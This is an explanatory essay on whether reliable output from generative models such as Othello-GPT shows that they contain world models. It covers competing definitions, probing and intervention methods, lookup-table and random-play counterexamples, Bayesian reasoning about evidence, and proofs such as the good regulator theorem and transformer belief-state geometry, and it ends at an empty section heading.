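# Does consistent output show that a generative model has a world model?

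## What a world model is and what the dispute is about

A generative model is a computer system that produces sequences, such as text, game moves or video frames, that resemble its training data. Most learn by predicting what comes next. A world model, in one common sense, is structure inside a system that represents the situation its output is about, such as the position on a game board or a taxi's location on a street map. Generative models produce valid output very reliably in many domains, and researchers disagree about whether this reliability shows that they contain world models.

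Much of the debate concerns a small language model called Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap one or more opposing discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. The model was not given these rules. Each training game was just a list of squares, and the model's only task was to predict the next square. After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time on games outside the training set, compared with 93.29% before training.

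There are two plausible explanations for this. Training may have given the network an internal record of which squares are empty, black or white, which it uses to work out legal moves. Or the network may have learned a large collection of heuristics, rules that give right answers in some range of cases without using all the relevant facts about the board. These heuristics could pick out legal moves from patterns in lists of moves, without any record of the board. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have simply memorised them. A low error rate on ordinary games fits both explanations, but they predict different results on unusual games and new tasks, where heuristics may fail.

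*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a generative model as a function $m$ that takes a sequence $s$ of tokens (units such as words or moves) and outputs a probability $m(a \mid s)$ for each token $a$ that might come next. In next-token prediction, the usual training task, the model receives the beginning of a training sequence and assigns these probabilities. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets more probability. To generate a sequence, a program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats.

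The state is the set of facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. In Othello, it is the board and whose turn it is. State differs from history because two different openings can reach the same board with the same player to move, and the legal continuations from there are identical. Othello-GPT receives only move histories, so if it has anything like a board inside, that must come from training. The next-token test, the most common check on such systems, checks whether the model's top prediction is valid in the true state. Output has surface consistency if it looks valid step by step, whatever produces it.

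### Four meanings of the term

Researchers use "world model" for at least four different things, and some of their disagreement comes from that alone.

The oldest use concerns prediction. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) treated the power to predict events as one of the basic properties of thought, one that lets people design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building it and waiting to see whether it collapses. Craik proposed that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions, and tries out alternatives on the model before acting. The model need not look like what it represents. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts Craik's example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of gears and shafts that looks nothing like the earth, moon and sea.

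Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built this idea into a program that plays video games. One network compressed each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers. A second network predicted the next compressed frame from those numbers, the action just taken and its own memory of earlier steps. A tiny controller with 867 parameters chose how to steer, accelerate and brake. The controller averaged 632 points with the compressed frame alone and 906 when it also had the predictor's memory. The game counts as solved at 900. For another game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's imitation of the game and then moved it to the real one. A world model of this kind is a simulator that predicts how the state changes, including in response to actions.

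A weaker sense requires no such prediction. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that a network's internal activity represent the current state in some nontrivial way, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. In *MetaOthello*, a study of networks that learn several variants of Othello at once, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) report that recent work has converged on roughly this representational sense and distinguishes it from the simulators of reinforcement learning (training agents by reward). That seems fair for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but it is too strong for AI research as a whole. The unqualified term "world model" is best kept for the representational sense.

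Vafa and colleagues' 2024 definition concerns output alone. Write $L^W(q)$ for the set of valid continuations from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ for the set of continuations that the model generates with non-negligible probability after the sequence $s$. The model recovers the domain's rules if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every valid state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it. Nothing here mentions the network's insides. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model meets this standard exactly when its next-token predictions are exactly right, that is, when it gives non-negligible probability to all the valid next tokens and to no others.

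That theorem is the best argument for the next-token test, but it covers only perfect prediction. A model whose predictions are 99.9% valid isn't guaranteed to be 99.9% of the way to the right structure. The usual test also checks only the top prediction, while the theorem concerns every token with non-negligible probability. So Vafa and colleagues add coherence tests, which check whether a model treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state, and differently when they lead to different states.

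The last sense concerns learning. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) treat a trained network as a learner that takes a small new dataset and returns a new function. They define a world model as a set of states $\Phi$ and a mapping $\phi$ from inputs to states. A new task fits the world model if the right answer depends on the input only through its state, so that $y = g(\phi(x))$ for some function $g$. The network has the world model if, after adapting to a few examples of such tasks, it tends to give the same answer for inputs that share a state and typically gives different answers for inputs that do not. The reasoning behind this kind of check, called a transfer test, is that any learner with limited data must favour some extrapolations over others, and the ones it favours reveal which structure it relies on.

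A system can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a table that lists the result of every sequence of moves. Its output would follow the rules perfectly, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. A robot might have an accurate record of its own position but no way to predict how a left turn would change it, in which case it has a world model but no simulator. The reverse is also possible. According to a footnote in the 2025 definition paper, Ha and Schmidhuber's networks are successful simulators but do not necessarily contain a world model in the representational sense.

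Trained networks can also produce mostly valid output but perform poorly on tests for a world model. One network trained on Manhattan taxi routes almost always proposed a legal turn, and its activations encoded the current intersection, but it did badly on coherence tests. Other networks mostly predicted legal Othello moves, but they made little use of the state of the board when Vafa and colleagues adapted them to new tasks in 2025.

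Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give two reasons for preferring a definition that requires looking inside the network. First, the heated debates are about how systems work, not how accurate they are. Second, the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to new kinds of input. But the second reason also supports testing behaviour, since researchers can try new inputs directly. Vafa and colleagues defend their transfer test partly on the ground that the internal mechanisms of large networks are hard to understand and may not reflect behaviour on new data. Still, a transfer test cannot locate the structure or give an engineer a way to manipulate it, so someone who wants to explain or control a network has to examine its internals.

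Outside interpretability, people use the term even more loosely. The Associated Press (AP) reported in June 2026 that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading advocate of world models, said it "is quickly becoming a buzzword". He uses it in Craik's sense, for a model that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, founder of the startup World Labs, called it "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". She noted that people apply it to a video model whose flames are beautiful but physically impossible, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately. She divides the field into renderers, which are designed for visual quality; simulators, which represent a world's physical structure accurately enough to train machines in the simulation; and planners, which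 are meant to predict what a robot or agent should do.

*World Models* (2026), a survey that shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, reports that no universally accepted definition exists, and that a video generator that scores well for visual quality may be called a world model even if it cannot take actions into account. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves task performance, so strong results under one definition are not comparable with results under another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to compressed models of how the physical world changes state. That definition would exclude Othello-GPT, however accurately it represents the board.

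### The representational definition, step by step

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate their definition with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The world, $W$, is the real living room. A camera acts as a function $\alpha$ from the room to the space $X$ of possible images. A neural network $f$ maps an image to motor signals in $Y$. Every camera-guided robot fits this description, with or without a world model.

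The next step is to cut the network in two. Its early layers compute a function $f_1$, which turns the image into a long list of internal activations, a point in a space $Z$. Its later layers compute $f_2$, which turns those activations into motor signals, so that $f = f_2 \circ f_1$ (first apply $f_1$, then $f_2$). Now let $M$ be something much simpler than the room: the robot's position on a floor plan. A modelling function $\varphi_1$ takes the real room to the right point on the plan. The activations contain the world model $M$ if some function $g$ reads the same point off them:

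$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The equation means that going straight from the room to the floor plan gives the same answer as photographing the room, running the early layers on the photo and reading the position off the activations. Real networks rarely satisfy it exactly, so Li and colleagues require only a good approximation.

As it stands, the definition is empty, because anyone could choose an arbitrary $g$, define $\varphi_1$ as whatever comes out, and find a world model in every network. The researcher must therefore restrict both functions to classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Researchers usually choose a linear function for $g$, which is a weighted sum of activations. A very complicated $g$ might perform all the computation itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Simplicity is harder to define for $\varphi_1$, which maps from the world.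 In a mathematical domain such as modular arithmetic, the ordinary notions of simplicity are enough. For a living room, Li and colleagues use functions that a person can reasonably understand, and they concede that this class is vague.

Simple functions can still match for uninteresting reasons, which three further conditions address. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function reads $M$ directly off the input. Otherwise the data already contained the world model, and the early layers only passed it along. For example, a linear function can roughly recover the locations of places from counts of which words occur together.

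Dynamical systems provide a more striking example. Suppose a system's state consists of $n$ numbers that change over time, and a network receives only one measurement per time step. A theorem that Floris Takens published in 1981 shows that, under mild conditions, $2n+1$ successive measurements placed side by side already form a smooth, reversible copy of the state. So even if the full state can be found in the network's activations, which would look like impressive learning, the network may have done little more than keep its input.

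A world model is *emergent* if no comparably simple function reads it off the output. This excludes cases in which the task itself forces the representation. If engineers train a network to measure the sentiment of a text, nobody should be surprised to find sentiment represented halfway through. (Other writers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

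The remaining condition is that the world model be *causal*, which excludes the idle map. Suppose the activations fall into two parts, one of which contains a perfect floor plan, and the later layers use only the other part. The plan could be both learned and emergent and still have no effect on where the robot goes. In the strongest version of the condition, $M$ determines the whole output, meaning that there is a function $\varphi_2$ such that $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$. Li and colleagues think this may be attainable for small synthetic tasks but doubt that anyone will find such a world model inside ChatGPT. The weaker version requires that $M$ determine some aspect of the output that varies from case to case.

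Their example of the weaker version is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed that neuron's value, the network wrote positive text at one setting and negative text at another. The neuron controls the tone but does not determine the next character.

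Li and colleagues also allow for *local* world models, which hold only for some situations, such as text about one narrow domain. They suspect that local models are the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers test for a world model in this sense with two techniques. The first is a probe, a simple function that estimates $g$ from data. The researcher runs the network on many inputs and records its activations along with the true state, which is easy to compute for a board game. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these pairs to predict the state from the activations, and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations carry information about the state.

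A probe can succeed even if the network does not use the information the probe reads. Activations usually form a space of hundreds of dimensions or more (512 in Othello-GPT), and some linear function of them may well pick out a simple feature of the world that the later layers ignore. Several different descriptions of the state may also be readable from the same activations, and Vafa and colleagues argue that a standard probe cannot show which of them the network relies on. The probe may even be doing the computation itself. The Othello-GPT researchers guarded against this by training the same probes on a network with random weights and comparing the results. That comparison is a good check on the probe, but it cannot show whether the network uses the representation. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the state may be present in a form that the chosen class of functions cannot read.

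An intervention goes further than probing because it changes the activations and measures the effect on the output. For Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues took activations that the probe decoded as a board $B$. They adjusted them until the probe decoded a board $B'$ that differed in one square, then let the network finish its computation. The two boards allow different sets of legal moves. If the network's predictions now fit $B'$ and no longer fit $B$, the representation has a causal effect on the output, which probing alone cannot establish.

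Even a network whose predictions follow an edited board may depend on heuristics for part of its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat an approximate match with their definition as evidence for a world model that explains only some of what the system does.

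## Programs that give consistent output without a model

The case against inferring a world model from consistent output has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some programs produce consistent output in a domain without having a world model of it.
2. If a program could produce the same output without a world model, the output is no evidence that it has one.
3. Therefore, consistent output alone is no evidence of a world model.

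Two simple programs show that the first premise is true. One stores every answer in advance, and the other picks its moves at random. The second premise is too strong. Without it, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that consistent output does not prove that a system has a world model.

### A table of every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine takes a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in that time. A large team of programmers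 lists every conversation in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

The machine then needs only a search procedure. When the judge types sentence A, it finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out the second sentence, B. When the judge types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out the fourth sentence. The machine responds sensibly to anything the judge types during the hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun deserves the credit.

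Block compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other's board. The moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of the player's own skill. For Block, the machine is unintelligent because its processing is extremely simple, not because its intelligence is borrowed. He adds in a footnote that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. The fact that nobody writes trained networks' answers by hand therefore doesn't make the example less relevant to them.

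A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes Block's diagnosis and contends that the machine's lack of intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. The example applies here whichever view is right, because two systems with identical behaviour can still differ in whether they represent the state.

Nobody could build Block's machine, but the tic-tac-toe table that Li and colleagues mention would be easy to build. If play continued after a win until the board was full, there would be 986,410 possible sequences of moves, including those of unfinished games. The table has a row for each sequence but no entries for board positions. If X takes the centre, O takes the top left and X takes the bottom right, the board is the same as if X had made those two moves in the opposite order. The table stores the two sequences in separate rows, and a programmer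 could change one without affecting the other.

The programmer could then merge all the rows that share a board and record which board each further move leads to. The new program needs at most 19,683 entries, since each of the nine squares is empty, X or O. The entry in use represents the current position, so this program arguably has a world model, even though it still looks up its answers. The original table lacks one because it organises its answers by the sequence of moves instead of by the current board.

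### Random moves in cumulative Connect-4

The second program comes from the 2024 paper by Vafa and colleagues. It plays cumulative Connect-4, a game on a grid with 7 columns and $n$ rows. Two players take turns dropping discs into columns. Unlike ordinary Connect-4, play continues until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. The state is therefore a list of seven numbers, the count of discs in each column.

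The program gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every history. It ignores the moves so far, so it contains no information about the board. But if $n = 1000$, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states. Each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, which makes $1001^7$ states, and in $1000^7$ of them no column is full. The share of states in which all seven moves are legal is

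$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 99.3\%.$$

In all of those states, the program's predictions are exactly right, because it gives positive probability to seven columns and all seven are legal. Most of the remaining states have just one full column, so even there a random pick is usually legal. Averaged over all states, a random pick is legal 99.9% of the time. (This calculation counts every state once. Complete games always end on crowded boards, so the score on recorded games of random play would be somewhat lower, though it too approaches 100% as the number of rows grows.)

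The next-token test cannot catch this program because most boards differ in ways that do not affect the next move. For example, an empty board and a board with one disc in column 1 allow the same seven moves. The shortest sequence of moves that is legal on one board but not the other is 1,000 discs dropped into column 1, the last of which fits only on the empty board. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, guarantees that some sequence will separate any two states that really differ, but that sequence may be longer than the single move the next-token test checks.

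Other tests of the output would easily detect the program. The next-token test supplies a legal history and requires only one more move, so mistakes never accumulate. If the program had to play a whole game by itself, it would need to put exactly 1,000 discs in each column, and 7,000 random picks do that about once in 94 billion attempts. Coherence tests would also detect it because it treats every board the same. Block's table is much harder to detect because it would pass any test of its output that fits within the hour.

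### Exact and nearly exact prediction

In domains with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model recovers the rules if and only if it allows exactly the valid next tokens in every state. This is Proposition 2.3 in the paper by Vafa and colleagues, and it is the basis for the next-token test. A model that recovers the rules allows exactly the valid continuations, including those one token long, so it allows exactly the valid next tokens. Conversely, a continuation is valid just when each of its steps is valid, so a model that allows exactly the valid tokens at every step can generate every valid continuation and no invalid ones.

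Nearly exact prediction does not give this guarantee, because the errors may occur in exactly the states where the structure matters. This happens in cumulative Connect-4, where the only restriction is that nobody may play in a full column. The random program gives positive probability to a full column in every state that has one, so its 99.3% comes entirely from states with no full column, where no mistake is possible.

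By contrast, a complete lookup table, which lists the legal moves after every possible Othello history, satisfies the proposition. Its predictions are exact, so it fully recovers the rules of Othello under Vafa and colleagues' behavioural definition. But it fails the representational definition, because only the program's current row varies with the game, and that row's label is just the list of moves so far. To work out the board from this label, a probe would have to replay the game, which is far too much computation for a simple function.

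Allowing *all* the valid tokens, as the proposition requires, is much harder than producing some valid ones. Theoretical work on programs that learn from examples makes this gap precise. In a problem Gold introduced in 1967, a learner sees more and more strings from an unknown language and must eventually identify it from a list of candidates. Gold showed that this is impossible for some simple infinite lists. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) required the learner only to produce new, valid strings from some point on. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable list, including those for which identification is impossible.

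For example, suppose the "language" is either the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones, or the set of whole numbers from some unknown lower limit upwards. No finite set of examples can show that there is no lower limit, because the limit may lie just below the smallest number seen so far. But a program that always adds one to the largest number it has seen will never produce an invalid answer. Its output is consistent but very narrow, and does not show where the language ends.

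Later results suggest that this narrowness is a general problem. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) cites a proof that, for a large family of language models, generating only valid strings while covering the whole language is impossible in general. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) describes a hierarchy of tasks between generation and identification, ranked by how much of the language the learner must cover. The usual next-token test is at the easy end of this hierarchy because it ignores valid moves the model leaves out.

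### The reply from size

Block considered the obvious objection to lookup tables, that nobody could store one for any rich domain. He supposed that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence.

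A lookup table covering every possible input could not physically exist, so it cannot explain what an actual trained network such as Othello-GPT does. A network has limited storage and can hold at most a partial table, which should fail on inputs that are not in it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12. Success on unseen inputs is therefore strong evidence against lookup, and Othello-GPT still played legally after its trainers withheld a quarter of the game tree.

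Yetman also discusses a test of colour names by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The model might have memorised the standard pairs from the web, so the researchers also shifted all the pairings systematically, which made the individual pairs unfamiliar but kept the relations between colours intact. The model scored 36% on the shifted pairings and 13% when the researchers scrambled the pairings at random. Yetman concludes that such results make it highly implausible that the model looks up answers in a stored list of colour codes, but do not by themselves establish how it works.

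The argument that the network is too small to hold a lookup table succeeds, but it relies on a premise about the network as well as on its output. Block makes a similar point about a proposal to define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without exponential growth in the resources required. The condition on resources concerns internal processing, so anyone who adds it has conceded that internal processing matters.

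Even if a model doesn't use a complete table, it might use heuristics, which generalise to new inputs and take up little space. Block describes an early example, Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and ranked them. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", then "father" outranked "everybody", and the program might ask what else came to mind about their father, without having that sentence stored in advance. Block suggests that a feasible version of his machine might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with such heuristics. This combination seems a more realistic alternative to a world model than the complete table, since a network could memorise common cases and use heuristics for the rest.

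Some critics of language models have proposed something in between, a fuzzy table that matches new inputs to similar stored ones. Yetman's example is an English-to-French program that groups words by the pairs of letters they contain. It has an entry for "kitten" but none for "kitty". Because the two words share several letter pairs, the program correctly translates "kitty" as *chaton*. Yetman replies that the groups are learned representations of the input, so a fuzzy table still relies on representation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the program has a world model, because the groups represent spelling and nothing in the program stands for a cat.

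### Evidence that falls short of proof

Consistent output can be evidence of a world model even if a program without one could have produced it, contrary to the second premise of the sceptical argument. Similarly, a positive medical test is evidence of a disease even though healthy people sometimes test positive. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often sick people test positive.

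Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, makes the comparison explicit. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a system has a world model, $R$ a rival hypothesis about how it works and $E$ the observed output. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid R)}.$$

The first fraction on the right compares how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. The second compares how well they predict the output. If the second fraction is greater than 1, the output favours a world model over that rival, even if the rival could have produced it.

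Suppose that a system playing cumulative Connect-4 either has a world model and never plays illegally, or is the random program. One legal move, on a board drawn at random from all the states, multiplies the odds in favour of the world model by only 1.001. A hundred legal moves in a row multiply them by about 1.1, and 10,000 in a row multiply them by about 22,000. A score of "over 99%" on a short test is therefore almost no evidence of a world model here, but a long unbroken run of legal moves is strong evidence against random play.

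A complete lookup table also predicts perfect output, so when it is the rival, the second fraction is exactly 1 however long the test goes on, and the output is never evidence against the table. The reason to reject the table is the first fraction, because a table that large has essentially no chance of being inside a real network.

Heuristics are harder to dismiss because they fit easily into a network, which makes them plausible beforehand, and because a good enough collection may predict almost the same output as a world model. Othello-GPT's low error rate is excellent evidence that the network learned something in training, but much weaker evidence that it learned a board instead of many partial rules. It is difficult to say how much weaker, because "some collection of heuristics" is not a specific program with a known error rate. A sceptic can always explain another success by adding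 another rule, but each addition makes the explanation more complicated and, other things being equal, less plausible. The sceptic should therefore have to specify in advance where the heuristics would fail.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the output is about. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. When the islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get that reply. When she is fleeing from a bear and asks how to make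 a weapon from sticks, it can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller use the story to argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate. A system might fail to learn meaning in this sense and still have a world model, for example by representing a game board without grasping anyone's intentions. But the story is still relevant to what anyone can infer from consistent output. The octopus and the real correspondent would both produce plausible small talk, so small talk does little to distinguish them. The catapult reply is no better as evidence, because it is the islander who makes sense of it. A workable plan for fighting off the bear would be far more informative.

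Bender and Koller expected text-trained systems to fail requests like the last one. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Newer models handle such requests far better, but many have also learned from images and human feedback, which makes them imperfect tests of the argument. Their success still does not prove that they have a world model, since a system might assemble a sensible plan from written advice about bears and sticks. Consistent output would be proof only if it were impossible to produce without a world model.

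## Proofs that some reliable behaviour requires a model

Researchers have offered proofs that a system needs a model to achieve some kinds of success. This is the strongest general reply to the sceptic, because a proof would replace the comparison of probabilities with a guarantee. But all of these proofs assume behaviour much more demanding than merely valid output, such as perfect control, optimal prediction or success at a wide range of long-term goals. They also use "model" in different senses, some very weak.

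### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that anyone who designs a regulator, such as a control tower for an airport, must model the thing it regulates. They added that the brain, so far as it successfully and efficiently regulates an animal's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

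Let $S$ be the set of events in the system, $R$ the regulator's possible responses and $Z$ the possible outcomes. Each pair of an event and a response leads to one outcome. The events have fixed probabilities, and a regulator is a rule $p(R \mid S)$ that gives the probability of each response to each event. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

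$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log p(z_k).$$

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the probability spreads over more outcomes.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in the direction that makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to an event only when all the responses it uses lead to the same outcome, and it could then use just one of them. The result is a function $h: S \to R$ that gives one response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and a model of the system because its responses are the system's events mapped through $h$.

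This is a very weak sense of "model". Imagine a room that stays at 20°C in any weather as long as the door is shut. A regulator that always keeps the door shut is optimal, and its function $h$ maps every kind of weather to the same response. It satisfies the theorem but contains no information about the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues make this objection in *General agents contain world models* (2025) and do not regard a fixed rule for choosing actions as meaningful evidence of a model. The measure of success is also odd, since the room's temperature would also have zero entropy if a regulator reliably kept it at freezing point.

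Even if the responses do vary, $h$ only describes how the regulator reacts to the current event. It doesn't predict the next event, and the proof doesn't establish anything about what is inside the regulator. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) cites the theorem as implying that optimal regulation requires a model of the system's dynamics, which is more than Conant and Ashby proved.

Li and colleagues, who proposed the representational definition of a world model, found the 1970 paper inspiring but doubt that its theorem is useful for neural networks. They think its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. They do not discuss the premises individually, but two are clearly unrealistic. The regulator must be exactly optimal, and it must be the simplest of the optimal ones. Training guarantees neither, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that an optimal regulator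 need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex. A language model is also not much like a regulator, because its training rewards accurate probabilities rather than constant outcomes.

### Belief states and optimal prediction

Optimality is a more natural assumption for prediction, since most generative models learn by predicting. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits Conant and Ashby's paper in light of later fields, including computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must track to predict a process as well as possible. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this theory to predict what they should find inside a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

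The training data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between states that an observer never sees and emit a symbol at each step. The main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter. The most likely letter is A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3. That letter has probability 0.85, and the other two have probability 0.075 each.

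An observer who knows these rules still has to infer the current state from the letters. The observer's belief state $\eta$ is a list of the three states' probabilities given the letters so far. When a new letter $x$ arrives, the belief becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state and emitting $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

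Before any letters arrive, the belief is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Suppose the first letter is A. The states are equally likely before and after the move, so only the letter matters, and the belief becomes $(0.85, 0.075, 0.075)$. Then a B arrives. The process may have moved again, so state 1 now has probability $0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.05 = 0.7725$, and the other two have 0.11375 each. Multiplying these numbers by the probability of a B in each state gives $(0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085)$. Dividing by their sum gives

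$$\eta = (0.355,\ 0.593,\ 0.052).$$

If the same letters had arrived in the opposite order, the belief would be $(0.593, 0.355, 0.052)$. After AB, the next letter is B with probability 50% and A with probability 35%, and after BA these probabilities are swapped. An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish the two histories, even though they contain the same letters.

Every string of As, Bs and Cs is possible in Mess3, so a program that picked letters at random would get a perfect score on the next-token test. A model needs the belief states only to give accurate probabilities, which is a far stricter standard than valid output. Even generating strings with exactly the right statistics is easier than predicting them. A generator needs only the three hidden states and a source of random numbers, whereas an observer has to infer the current state, and its belief can take infinitely many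 values.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, then fitted a linear probe to its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The probe recovered the fractal from the final layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.02 in the probabilities.

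Several checks suggest that the probe did not create the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the data did about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

The fractal is weaker evidence of hidden structure than it looks. In Mess3 the probability that the next letter is A equals $0.11375 + 0.65875\,\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the probability of state 1, and the formulas for the other letters have the same form. Anyone who has the right next-letter probabilities can therefore recover the belief with a linear formula. By Li and colleagues' standard this world model isn't emergent, because a comparably simple function can compute it from the output.

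Shai and colleagues' other process, RRXOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. If an observer knows that a new cycle has just begun and sees the first bit, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the first bit still affects what follows, because the first two bits together determine the third. A predictor that didn't retain the first bit could predict the second as well as possible, but would have to guess the third.

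RRXOR has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit, but the transformer represented them differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched differences in next-bit predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). This is good evidence that training on the next token can lead a model to represent more than its next-token prediction. No single layer contained the whole pattern, which appeared only when the researchers applied the probe to the combined activations of all the layers.

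The mathematics does not guarantee these findings for transformers. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps only an internal summary of the past. If it predicts optimally, that summary must contain all the past information that helps to predict the future, because the network cannot reread earlier symbols. Shai and colleagues take this result from a 2001 paper by Shalizi and Crutchfield. A transformer can look back at the earlier symbols at every step, so it could wait to work out a distinction until that distinction became relevant. For transformers, the claim is therefore a hypothesis that the experiments support, not a theorem.

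Optimal prediction also does not require a *linear* representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the belief geometry linearly. The linear pattern is therefore an empirical fact about the networks they trained.

An optimal predictor must distinguish histories that imply different futures, but it may also distinguish histories that imply the same future. A complete lookup table with the right probabilities for every history does this and still predicts optimally. So even for recurrent networks, the argument from optimal prediction again needs a premise about the system's size or simplicity.

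Ordinary generative models are trained to predict, which is the kind of behaviour these proofs require, but they only approximate optimal prediction. In cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, a predictor that confused an empty board with a board with one disc would lose almost no accuracy, so training would do little to correct it. Shai and colleagues found that networks with better predictions represented the beliefs more accurately, but the processes they studied had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols.

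They think the theory explains why a network trained on board games should represent the board, since each board determines the probabilities of all future moves. For any realistic game, though, the full belief geometry would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet predict what the compression would discard. The experiments also don't show whether the networks have a mechanism that updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

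### Agents with long-term goals

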